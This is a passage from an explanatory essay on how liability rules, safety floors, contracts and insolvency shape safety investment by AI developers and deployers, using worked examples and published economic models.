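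Laufer and colleagues' own example uses a floor of 0.49 but lets the firms renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule. The split that maximizes their combined profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. That leaves the deployer so little that it would walk away if the developer added no safety, so each firm adds 0.245. Final safety is 0.49 with or without renegotiation, so a rule can backfire even when the developer still contributes.

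Their Theorem 3.1 generalises the example. In any game of this kind in which both firms keep some of the revenue, some floor on the deployer makes the product less safe, despite being below the level of safety the firms would have reached anyway. The proof uses a floor only slightly below that level. If the deployer lets safety fall to the floor, it loses very little revenue but saves a substantial sum by doing less work itself. In the example, with a floor of 0.49, it loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

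The range of floors that backfire depends on the revenue split. If the developer keeps 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it keeps 80%, the range starts at about 0.30, because the developer loses little by squeezing a deployer whose work it needs only up to the floor.

The published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. It proves that whenever the firms would have invested in both without a rule, some weak floor backfires. It also simulates almost 50,000 games with three methods of bargaining over revenue. Backfiring occurred under all three, but only for a narrow range of floors and with modest effects on safety.

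The condition about investing without a rule matters for health chatbots. Their users can hardly compare the safety of different products, so without liability the firms would spend almost nothing on safety, and a floor could only raise that amount. Weak floors become a danger there mainly if liability already gives the firms a reason to spend, as in the worked example.

### Floors on both firms

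The last row of the table sets a safety floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product. Compared with no rule, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. If the two firms were a single company, they would choose these same safety levels. Without the rule, separate firms each invest too little in safety, which is Holmstrom's team problem again.

The firms could not reach this result by a simple promise. Suppose they agree to add 0.5 each. Once the developer has done so, the deployer can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with earnings of 0.25 if it keeps the agreement. The developer would then earn only 0.125, less than if it had also added 0.25. It foresees this and adds only 0.25. A legal floor solves the problem by making the deployer's promise credible, so Laufer and colleagues suggest that firms might even ask for such regulation. An enforceable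 contract could do the same, if a court could measure the safety each firm had added.

A floor of 1 on the deployer alone produces an equally safe product at a higher cost. The deployer does most of the safety work but keeps none of the firms' combined profit, which is 0.414 instead of 0.5. A floor on the developer alone can't backfire in this model, because the deployer still adds its usual 0.25.

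### How far a standard of care acts like a floor

A negligence standard resembles a floor if breaking it would cost so much that the firm always complies. But the deployer's floor in this model applies to the finished product, including any safety the developer supplied, whereas negligence depends on what the deployer itself did. Suppose the law required the deployer to add at least 0.3 of its own. The developer could not raise the amount required of the deployer by doing less, so it would still add 0.25, and even this weak requirement would raise final safety to 0.55.

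Courts may blur the distinction. A judge could reasonably expect a health company to test more if it builds on a poorly aligned model. The deployer's standard of care would then rise as the lab's work got worse, and the lab could again leave work to the deployer. Product liability is even closer to a floor, because the test for a defect depends on how safe the finished product is, regardless of who made it safe. If only the deployer were liable for defects, the lab could leave work to it, as in the table. If the lab were liable too, it would lose some of that advantage, because each cut in its own work could increase the damages it owed.

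Unlike a floor, liability also lets a firm fall short and pay for the consequences, and the firm often pays nothing because no victim sues. Laufer and colleagues say that their model is too abstract to guide a choice between product liability and other tools such as taxes. The model shows one way that rules can go wrong, but not how often real liability rules would do so.

### A weak floor that changes nothing

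Tsoy models one developer that sells several competing deployers access to its AI. The deployers might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The deployers bear the resulting fines and damage to their reputation, and the developer bears none of it directly. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Finally, the deployers add their own safety work and compete for customers.

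Safety work in this model consists of collecting and training on more data. Each deployer chooses its own investment *k* to minimise its accident and safety costs:

*Ab*/(*k* + *n^ρ*)*^β* + *λk*

The developer's investment is *n*, and *ρ* is less than 1 because general safety data is less useful to a deployer than its own. Data can prevent accident costs of size *b*, and *A* measures how strongly a deployer's profit reacts to its costs. The price of the deployer's safety work is *λ*, and *β* sets how fast additional data reduces accidents.

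Let *Ab* be 100 and let *β* and *λ* be 1. The deployer then wants a total safety level of 10, because at that point another unit of safety costs one unit to provide and saves one unit of accident costs. The deployer adds 6 if the developer's work is worth 4 to it, and 8 if that work is worth 2. This resembles the earlier case where a lab and a health company could each run a filter that caught the same dangerous answers.

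The developer profits from safety only through its fees. Suppose there are ten deployers, and each saves the square root of whatever the developer spends on safety. The industry's net gain is largest when the developer spends 25, which saves each deployer 5, or 50 in total. But if bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it collects 25 in fees and only breaks even. It does better by spending 6.25, which saves the deployers 25 and earns the developer 12.5 in fees. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to spend more, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has invested.

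In this example the developer's underinvestment wastes money without making the product less safe. The deployers raise safety to 10 either way, but ten firms each do work that the developer could have done once for all of them. With enough deployers, the developer may find it profitable to exceed their target by itself, in which case they add nothing. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more when it charges by subscription than when it charges per use, because per-use charges make deployers cut their output.

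### What competition does to the deployers

Competition leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The agency profits from winning those customers, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because they only move from one agency to another.

The size of this effect depends on how many rivals there are and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. At 0.5, with *β* still at 1, two competing deployers each aim for about 15% more safety than would maximise their joint profit. With ten deployers, each aims for twice the level that would maximise their joint profit.

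However, each deployer aims for about a third less safety when there are ten than when there are two. With more rivals, each firm sells less, so it gains less from lowering its costs. Competition pushes safety above the level that is best for the industry, but it also shrinks the profits that pay for safety, so a regulator can't rely on adding competitors to make products safer.

Firms can spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit without spending too much for society, because total profit leaves out any harm to users that the firms don't pay for. The model's main measure of welfare leaves out this harm too. When Tsoy adds it, the best level of safety can be higher or lower than before. It can be lower because a safer product is cheaper to run and sells more, and greater use brings more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

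### Floors, fines and subsidies

If a regulator sets a minimum safety level of 8 for deployers, nothing changes, because they were already aiming for 10. If the minimum is 12, they add 2 more, and the developer doesn't cut back. If the minimum is too strict, deployers may stop using the model. A moderate minimum for the developer can raise the industry's profit by reducing duplicated work, but a severe one could drive the developer out of the market.

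Fines are the closest thing in the model to liability, and Tsoy compares the deployers' accident costs to liability that the law imposes after harm occurs. A fine that raises those costs by 21% moves the deployers' target only from 10 to 11, because each additional unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the last. If the law instead shifts part of the same liability from deployers to the developer, only the fees change.

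A subsidy for the deployers' safety work also raises their target, but it reduces the developer's investment, because the developer's contribution is worth less to deployers when their own safety work is cheaper. As long as deployers fill the gap up to their target, a subsidy for the developer saves the deployers money but doesn't make the product safer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give deployers an alternative when they negotiate with a developer. In Tsoy's model, this lowers the developer's fees but leaves its safety investment unchanged. Rival developers have the same effect if switching between them is hard enough to prevent a price war. A deployer that actually uses the open model must do all the additional safety work itself, and the product may end up less safe than one built on a paid model whose developer invested heavily in safety.

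### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues assuming quadratic costs and not directly modeling competition and bargaining. Competition is probably not the reason. In Tsoy's model, even a deployer with no rivals would add safety up to a fixed target, because it would still weigh accident costs against data. Bargaining over the revenue split didn't prevent backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' simulations either.

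This is partly because the deployer behaves differently in the two models when there is no rule. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the deployer adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so a floor creates a new duty to fill gaps, which the developer can exploit. In Tsoy's model, deployers with work left to do already fill any gap up to their target, so a floor below that target gives the developer nothing new to exploit.

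Whether a rule backfires also depends on how the developer's fee is set. Laufer and colleagues' developer takes a share of revenue, so the deployer's safety costs don't reduce its fee. Tsoy's developer negotiates over what is left after the deployer has paid for safety, so leaving work to the deployer reduces the fee. This difference is enough to prevent backfiring in the simple example. Suppose the developer gets half of the revenue that remains after the deployer's safety costs. Without a rule, the developer adds 0.25, the deployer adds 0.5, and the developer earns 0.1875. Under a floor of 0.7, a developer that added nothing would make the deployer spend 0.49 to bring in revenue of 0.7. The developer's half of the remainder would be only 0.105, so it keeps investing.

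A health company with twenty employees probably pays a list price that doesn't fall when its safety costs rise, so on pricing it is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. A large customer that negotiates its own contract is closer to Tsoy's. In the worked example, the deployer makes up part of what the developer leaves undone, which falls between the two models on this point. Backfiring therefore seems a real possibility for small deployers, but only when the legal minimum is slightly below what the firms would have done anyway. This risk is a better argument for putting some duties on developers than for having no rules for deployers.

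Neither model uses data on how AI firms responded to a rule. Laufer and colleagues draw their real cases from other industries. In one, journalists documented fatal crashes by delivery firms that worked for Amazon under strict financial and managerial policies. Amazon denied liability and held the contractors responsible. The case illustrates how a powerful firm can leave safety work to smaller ones, but it is weak evidence of backfiring because it doesn't show that the roads would have been safer with no rules at all.

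### Harms that a deployer cannot fix

Both models assume that the deployer can pay to make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, and that it never makes the product less safe. In practice, fine-tuning can make a product less safe, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. One advantage of a floor on the finished product is that it would require the deployer to check for such damage, which a floor on the developer alone would not do.

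Both models also assume that regulators can tell how safe a product is and punish any firm that falls short. If inspectors can see only the deployer's paperwork, the deployer may appear to meet the floor while the developer still cuts back on safety. The product could then be less safe than the floor requires.

Neither model fits catastrophic harm well. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows, and the calculations depend on accident costs being small compared with the firms' earnings. Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of harm into a single measure of safety, which a deployer can always raise by working harder. That is implausible for the most dangerous capabilities, because a company that uses an AI model over the internet can't remove information about making weapons from it or control what the lab's other customers do.

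Competition may also work differently among developers. In Tsoy's model, deployers spend more on safety when they compete because accidents raise their costs. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to develop advanced AI and found that competition may lead them to put speed ahead of safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). A lab in a race may gain more by finishing first than it expects to lose through accidents, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm from the worst ones.

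## How fees and contracts pass the cost on, and when they cannot

The fee a deployer pays for a model and the contract it signs can each move the cost of an accident from one firm to the other, whatever a court decides. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain at no cost will agree on the arrangement that is worth most to them together, whoever the law makes liable. Suppose a lab and a health company can both pay any award, bargain at little expense and observe each other's safety work. They should then agree on the same precautions however the law divides the damages between them, and the division would change only the price of the model.

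### The same safety at a different price

In the worked example, where all amounts are in thousands of dollars a year, the total cost is lowest when each firm spends 3.64 on safety. Expected harm is then 4.64, and the total cost is 11.9. Suppose the chatbot brings in 40 from its users, and neither firm earns anything without a deal. The firms then have 28.1 to share. If they share it equally, the fee depends on who pays the damages.

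| Who pays the damages | Developer's safety spending and damages | Deployer's safety spending and damages | Fee to developer | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 3.64 | 8.28 | **17.7** | 14 |
| Each firm pays half | 5.96 | 5.96 | **20** | 14 |
| Developer | 8.28 | 3.64 | **22.3** | 14 |

Moving all the damages from the deployer to the developer raises the fee by 4.64, the amount the developer now expects to pay in damages. Neither firm would gain from a deal with less safety, because the two would have less to share. But the contract has to fix each firm's safety spending as well as the fee. Otherwise a developer that owes no damages would take its fee and spend nothing on safety.

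Tsoy gets the same result in an extension of the model where the lab also bears some of the accident costs. The lab then negotiates with each deployer over the fee and the deployer's safety work together, because a liable lab wants deployers to do at least some of that work. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the lab, the lab charges more for access, and every firm invests as much in safety and earns as much profit as before. The lab may still invest too little, for the same reason as in the main model.

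The result is different if the lab becomes liable for harm that neither firm paid for before. The firms then have more to gain from preventing accidents, so they invest more. But the product also becomes more expensive to supply, so they sell less of it and have less reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest is proportional to

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*)(*b* + *b*ₚ)

The first bracket is the gap between the most any customer would pay, set at 1, and the costs that safety training can't reduce. Sales are proportional to this gap. The second bracket is the accident cost that training can prevent. The term *a*ₚ is the lab's new liability for unpreventable accidents, and *b*ₚ is its new liability for preventable ones.

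Suppose the first bracket is 0.5 and the second 0.02 before the change. If the new liability adds 0.01 for unpreventable accidents and 0.01 for preventable ones, the incentive rises by 47%, and the safety target of 10 from the earlier example rises to about 12. If it adds 0.01 for unpreventable accidents but only 0.0002 for preventable ones, the incentive falls by about 1%. Tsoy concludes that whether safety rises or falls depends on how preventable the accidents are. With numbers like these, however, safety falls only if nearly all the new liability is for accidents that no training could prevent.

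### What the labs' terms do with injury claims

Real contracts between labs and deployers rely on indemnities, which are promises by one firm to cover the other's liability. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and the customer promises to cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's applications. OpenAI supplies the service "as is", and the customer alone is responsible for judging whether the outputs are accurate enough for its purpose.

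Under OpenAI's terms, neither OpenAI nor its customer can owe the other more than the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A newer version of the terms took effect in January 2026 and keeps the twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such terms.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar cap, which expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic also covers its customers only against intellectual property claims, but it asks for less in return. The customer must cover claims about data it supplied, or about uses that break Anthropic's usage policy or certain other restrictions. The terms do not require it to cover claims that merely relate to its application.

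| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lab covers the customer against | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer covers the lab against | Claims related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to its data, or to use that breaks the policy or certain restrictions |
| Cap on other liability between them | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |

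The kidney patient never signed these terms, so they do not stop her from suing the lab. If she sued it and won $1 million, OpenAI's 2025 wording would require the health company to reimburse the lab in full, if it could. If she sued the company instead, it could recover at most a year's fees from the lab, perhaps $30,000, and only if it had a claim against the lab. Under Anthropic's terms, a company that had followed the usage policy would not have to indemnify the lab, so each firm would probably bear most of what the court ordered it to pay.

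This affects safety as well as money. If a court split the damages equally and the OpenAI wording applied, the health company would pay both halves. In the worked example, the total cost would rise from 12.7 to 19 unless the company could also get the lab to promise a certain level of safety work. OpenAI's agreement contains no such promise and guarantees only that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. The contract therefore moves the cost of injuries to the deployer without the commitment to safety work that Coase's argument requires.

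OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and make customers responsible for obeying the law in any medical use. The terms also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

The same terms show that a lab can write a better bargain that gives both firms a reason to take care, as strict liability with a defence does. OpenAI covers business customers if a model's output infringes copyright, but not if the customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features, or should have known the output was likely to infringe. A lab could offer to pay for injuries on similar conditions, such as testing by the customer and human review. Perhaps labs don't because the size of an injury award depends on uses they can't observe.

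### When bargaining is expensive or there is no fee

Unequal bargaining power is a weaker explanation for bad contract terms than it seems. If bargaining costs nothing, a powerful lab does better to offer the terms that create the most value, and take most of that value through the fee, than to insist on wasteful ones. The customer would then pay more than under equal bargaining power, but for an equally safe product.

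A lab with thousands of customers can't negotiate separately with each of them. In the worked example, if the deployer is liable, agreeing on safety work reduces the total cost from $19,000 to $11,900 a year, a saving of about $7,000. If the lawyers cost $10,000 a year, the firms will sign the standard terms instead. A lab also can't easily offer every customer a generous indemnity, because the offer would be most attractive to careless customers. A health company with twenty employees can't pay for safer training of a model that the lab sells to everybody.

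Large customers can get different terms. OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity from the version of its agreement that the US General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved in April 2026. It also lifted the cap on its own liability for injury or death caused by its negligence. Bargaining power may not explain the dropped indemnity, since US law generally bars federal agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. But the agreement shows that OpenAI will sell its services without the clause that shifts injury claims to the deployer.

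A developer that gives away an open-weight model has no fee to raise. If courts made it pay for injuries, it could only absorb the cost or stop releasing models. It might attach a licence that disclaims liability, but a patient who never saw the licence hasn't agreed to it.

The absence of a fee can also distort the deployer's choice of model. Suppose the law makes only developers liable. A paid lab then adds its expected damages of 4.64 to its fee. If the open model comes from volunteers whom nobody can find or sue, a deployer that uses it avoids this cost, although patients are still injured. The deployer may then choose the open model even if the paid one is safer. Making the deployer liable removes the open model's advantage, because the deployer then pays for the harm whichever model it uses.

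### Safety work that the buyer cannot see

Even if the two firms could negotiate at no cost, the health company might not be able to tell how much safety work the lab had done. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses this problem for hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that AI systems sometimes produce. In its model, a developer chooses how reliable to make its system, and a human decision-maker, such as a doctor, decides whether to trust the system without being able to observe that choice.

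Suppose a clinic is considering a treatment that earns it 4 but has a 30% chance of harming the patient. The harm would amount to 20, and the clinic would also lose 4 in reputation, which it can't recover from anyone. Without more information, the clinic should decline, because the expected loss of 7.2 exceeds the gain of 4.

The clinic can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The recommendation is correct when the system is reliable and has a 50% chance of being correct when it hallucinates. The clinic can check a recommendation at a cost of 0.2, and a check exposes a hallucination 80% of the time. Everyone knows the baseline reliability that existing technology provides, but only the developer knows whether it has spent anything to improve on that baseline.

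De Chiara and colleagues compare liability on the operator, here the clinic, with liability on the developer. The developer pays only if the clinic followed the system's advice. With the numbers from their own illustration, the model gives these results:

| Baseline reliability | Who is liable | Reliability chosen | Does the clinic check? | Chance of harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Clinic | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | **1.12** |
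| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Clinic | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | **2.19** |
| 90% | Clinic | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | **2.60** |

Net value is the benefit of the treatments minus all harm, lost reputation, checking and investment by the developer.

If the clinic is liable, it makes the right decisions about when to check and when to treat, but the developer never improves the system beyond the baseline. The clinic would pay more for a better system, but it can't see the improvement, so the developer would spend money on it and still get the same price. If the developer is liable, it improves the system to reduce its own damages, but the clinic stops checking because it no longer pays for the harm.

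Making the clinic liable can therefore be the better rule only when it leads to checking that is worth the cost. In this example, it is better up to a baseline of about 65%. Once the technology is good enough that nobody would check under either rule, making the developer liable is better because the developer then at least improves the system. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

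A higher net value can come with more injuries. At a baseline of 80%, developer liability produces the higher net value even though it makes harm almost three times as likely. Checking costs money and leads the clinic to reject some hallucinated answers that happened to be right. A legislature that cared more about injuries than net value might keep the clinic liable for longer than would maximize net value in the model.

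In the model, a clinic that is better at catching errors can end up with a worse system, because the developer expects to pay for fewer accidents and so invests less. A clinic that cares a lot about its reputation may use the system too little under developer liability, because it knows that it won't check the advice and that compensation from the developer would not repair its reputation. When the activity is safe enough to be worth doing without any advice, developer liability is always the better of the two rules.

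If the clinic could see how reliable the system was, making the clinic liable would be enough to raise net value from 1.12 to 1.33, the highest possible. The developer would raise reliability from a baseline of 50% to 64% because it could charge for the improvement, and the clinic would still check. As in Coase's argument, the fee would cover the cost of the safety work. De Chiara and colleagues point out that Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier reached a similar result for ordinary products in 2005, when users can afford to pay for the harm they cause.

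The real market is probably somewhere between the hidden and visible cases. The economic model assumes a single sale, whereas labs sell to the same customers for years and lose business if their AI systems perform badly. Outsiders also test these systems. But a health company can learn little from a general test score about how well a system answers kidney patients, so much of the relevant safety work remains hidden.

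Even when safety work is hidden, the firms can still choose the best division of damages themselves. A lab whose customers can't see its safety work could promise to pay for injuries, which would give it a reason to do the work and make its product more attractive. De Chiara and colleagues interpret Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims this way. On this reasoning, leaving injury claims with the customer makes sense where the customer's checks are important, as they may be in medicine, but less sense for a model so reliable that customers have stopped checking.

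De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer pay only if the clinic checked the answer. This preserves both firms' incentives in some cases, but a court must be able to find out whether the clinic checked and what it found. Otherwise a clinic with little reputation to lose could check the answer, find a hallucination, say nothing and treat the patient anyway, knowing that the developer would pay. Even if courts had better evidence, clinics might run useless checks just to avoid liability.

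### Making the work visible

The obvious way to reveal hidden safety work is to document it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend that labs document how they test their models and manage risks, and cite aviation as one example. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to keep records that let an auditor trace their work through the software's whole life. With similar records from a lab, a health company could check whether a model's training had covered patients with other conditions, and pay more if it had. A lab that was liable for injuries would want records from the health company too.

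Existing contracts let developers and deployers check on each other in limited ways. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI offers customers independent audit reports once a year on request, but these cover security, not the accuracy of answers. Anthropic can check that customers follow its usage policy by asking them how they use its services. Neither arrangement would let one firm pay the other for a specific amount of safety work.

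Records also matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just what is common. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could similarly compare a lab's records with the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Kierans and colleagues expect good documentation to reduce a responsible lab's liability, which would benefit both the lab and the public.

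That is plausible for a lab with good records, but records can also help the victim. If the lab in the kidney case had written down that its model often ignored other illnesses, the patient's lawyer would want that document. A lab that expects to be sued may therefore prefer not to look for such problems or write them down. This is a reason to make documentation a legal duty instead of relying on labs to volunteer it.

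A duty can still produce paperwork without improving safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Documents help a deployer set a price only if they show how often the model fails in the deployer's kind of use, and a list of completed procedures can't show that. A deployer would learn more from test results that an independent evaluator had reproduced.

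### The case for leaving the split to contract

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball proposes a system based on contracts. He argues that firms that deal with each other are best placed to divide the cost of foreseeable harms. AI systems could negotiate the terms for both sides, based on the estimated risk of each use. A lab might promise a florist millions of dollars in cover but offer a hospital much less. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. In return, AI companies would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm that do not depend on a contract.

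Ball's proposal addresses two of the obstacles to Coase's result. Automated negotiation would make it cheap to write a separate contract for each customer. Labs would also have to publish basic information about training, reliability and test results, and Ball hopes for a large market in independent evaluations. He doesn't think the system would suit catastrophic risks. For ordinary harms, he argues that agreed terms would be more predictable than lawsuits, which he compares to a casino where a few lucky claimants win large sums.

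A reader commented that this misses the central question, which is what a careless developer owes an injured person who has no contract with it. That person never agreed to the terms, and the terms she would accept depend on what she could win in court without them. If the law shields the developer from liability, the loss falls on someone who could have done much less to prevent it.

Suppose the two firms in the worked example bargain perfectly, but their contract promises injured bystanders compensation for only a quarter of their harm. The firms then treat each injury as a loss of 25 instead of 100. They agree to spend 1.92 each on safety instead of 3.64, and the chance of harm rises from 4.6% to 11.7%. The total cost, including uncompensated harm, rises from 11.9 to 15.5. Better bargaining between the firms cannot fix this, because both gain from promising bystanders less.

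Legislators could require contracts between developers and deployers to compensate bystanders in full. The firms would then choose the best precautions, but the requirement would serve the same purpose as tort law. Contracts are a good way to decide which firm pays, but without a legal requirement the firms have no reason to set the total payment at the right level.

Ball's complaint about lawsuits is stronger, since expensive and unpredictable litigation wastes money whoever wins. The reader answered that these costs also stop victims from bringing good claims, and that making courts cheaper would be better than removing the right to sue. A contract that paid victims automatically could spare them the litigation, if it paid them about as much as they had lost.

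## When the deployer cannot pay: joint and several liability

Dividing damages between a lab and a health company achieves little if the company cannot pay its part. Suppose a court awards the kidney patient $1 million and assigns half to each firm, but the company has only $200,000. The company goes bankrupt and leaves $300,000 of its half unpaid. A contract does not solve this, because the company's promise to reimburse the lab is also worth at most $200,000.

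The law has two main ways to deal with the missing $300,000. Under several liability, each firm owes the victim only its own share, so the patient collects $500,000 from the lab and $200,000 from the company and bears the rest herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1 million from the lab. The lab then has a right to recover the company's half, called recourse, but gets back only $200,000.

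### A firm acts on what it can lose

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats a large award as if it equaled the firm's assets. A firm with $30,000 in assets has the same financial reason to prevent a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one.

In the single-firm example, where an injury costs $1 million, a firm that can pay spends $9,000 a year on safety, and the chance of injury is 1%. A firm worth $200,000 spends about $3,500, and the chance is 2.2%. The smaller firm is also too willing to launch. Its safety spending and what it expects to pay for injuries come to about $7,900 a year, so it would offer a chatbot that earned $15,000 before those costs, even though safety spending and the full expected cost of injuries total about $25,800. Shavell gives the example of an electric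 utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Such firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. A firm with $200,000 in assets that bought $1 million of cover would spend four-fifths of the premium on losses it would never bear without insurance. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm buys no cover, and a risk-averse firm buys none if its assets are below a certain level.

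### Who covers the shortfall

In the worked example with two firms, harm of 100 occurs with probability 1/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)), where *x* is the developer's safety spending and *y* the deployer's. Suppose each firm's share of the damages is 50, but the deployer has assets of only 20. Like Shavell's model, the example assumes that safety spending does not reduce the assets available for damages. The deployer can lose at most 20, so under either rule it minimises *y* + 20/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)). It spends until (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)² = 20.

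Under several liability, the developer pays 50 and stops spending on safety when (1 + *x*)²(1 + *y*) = 50. Dividing this condition by the deployer's gives 1 + *x* = 2.5(1 + *y*). Substituting that into the deployer's condition gives (1 + *y*)³ = 8, so the deployer spends 1 and the developer spends 4.

Under joint and several liability, the developer pays 100 and recovers 20, so it bears 80. Its condition becomes (1 + *x*)²(1 + *y*) = 80, which makes 1 + *x* four times 1 + *y*. Then (1 + *y*)³ = 5, so the deployer spends 0.71 and the developer spends 5.84.

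| | Developer spends | Deployer spends | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | 2.68 | 2.68 | 7.37 | **12.7** |
| Deployer worth 20, several liability | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15.0 |
| Deployer worth 20, joint and several liability | 5.84 | 0.71 | 8.55 | 15.1 |

Joint and several liability moves safety spending to the developer and makes harm less likely, but it does not lower the total cost. The developer spends 1.84 more, which would have reduced the total to about 14.2 if the deployer had kept spending 1. But the deployer responds to the safer model by spending 0.29 less, and this small cut cancels the saving because the deployer's last dollar was preventing about five dollars of harm.

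The comparison changes with the deployer's wealth:

| Deployer's assets | Chance of harm, several | Chance of harm, joint and several | Total cost, several | Total cost, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 10% | 20.2 | **19.0** |
| 10 | 12.6% | 10.4% | **18.2** | 18.7 |
| 20 | 10% | 8.6% | **15.0** | 15.1 |
| 30 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 13.7 | **13.6** |
| 50 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.7 | 12.7 |

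A deployer with no assets spends nothing on safety under either rule, so making the developer pay more has no drawback. A deployer worth 10 still spends a little under several liability and almost nothing under joint and several liability. In every row where the deployer cannot pay its share, harm is less likely under joint and several liability, but total cost is slightly higher in some of those rows and slightly lower in others.

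The case for joint and several liability is stronger when the firms can also decide whether to offer the product. If the deployer is worth 20, several liability leaves 30 of every 100 in damages unpaid, so the firms together bear only 12 of the total cost of 15. They would offer a chatbot worth 14 to its users, at a net loss to society of 1. Under joint and several liability, they would bear the whole cost of 15.1 and would not offer it.

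These figures assume that the developer seeks recourse from the deployer. If suing the deployer would cost more than the 20 the developer could recover, the developer may not sue. The deployer then risks nothing, and the total cost is 19, as when only the developer is liable. Joint and several liability is therefore much worse when victims sue only the rich firm and that firm does not pursue the poor one.

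### Negligence and insolvency

In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) defended joint and several liability as efficient under negligence, because a firm that alone falls short of the standard of care owes the full loss. Their argument works only if courts set the right standard and firms know it, as Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) explain in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) found that several of the rules courts use to apportion damages are inefficient. Under strict liability, joint and several liability and several liability lead firms to take the same care, as long as both firms can pay.

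Negligence works better than strict liability when a firm has few assets. Shavell explains that a firm taking proper care avoids liability entirely under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes the firm less likely to have to pay. In the worked example, suppose the court requires each firm to spend 3.64 and the developer complies. A deployer with assets *w* that spends less than this chooses its spending *y* to minimise *y* + *w*/(4.64(1 + *y*)). Its lowest possible cost exceeds 3.64 once *w* is above about 25, so a deployer that can pay only a quarter of the harm spends the required 3.64. Under strict liability with equal several shares, the same deployer would spend only 1.32.

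A deployer worth 20 is too poor for this to work. It spends 1.08 on safety, and the chance of harm is 10.4%. If harm occurs, the victim recovers only 20 of her loss of 100. Joint and several liability does not help her, because it applies only when both firms are liable, and the careful developer owes nothing.

Insolvency also undermines strict liability for the developer with a defence if the deployer took too little care, a rule that did well when both firms could pay. When the developer spends 3.64, a deployer worth 20 prefers to be careless. Only the deployer is then liable, so the developer stops spending on safety. That makes an accident so likely that the deployer prefers to take enough care. The developer is then liable again, so no pair of spending levels is stable. A legislature could fix this by making the developer cover whatever a careless deployer cannot pay. The firms would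 then spend 5.84 and 0.71, as under joint and several liability.

The developer's own wealth can matter too. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect in which one firm's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent. Suppose a developer worth 60 works with a deployer that has nothing, and the developer can spend 20 on precautions that reduce a certain loss from 200 to 70. Under several liability with equal shares, the developer takes the precautions, because 20 plus 35 in damages is less than the 60 it would lose by being careless. Under joint and several liability, it would owe all 70 even with the precautions and go bankrupt, so it has no reason to spend the 20.

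In their model, joint and several liability gives better results than several liability if the solvent firm is rich, worse results in a middle range of wealth, and the same results if both firms are poor. They add that the effect disappears in a model where one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's. Tirole studies a similar problem, in which a firm that must guarantee another's liabilities may be unable to pay. A large lab facing a $1 million claim is far above the middle range, but a start-up that trains its own models could fall within it.

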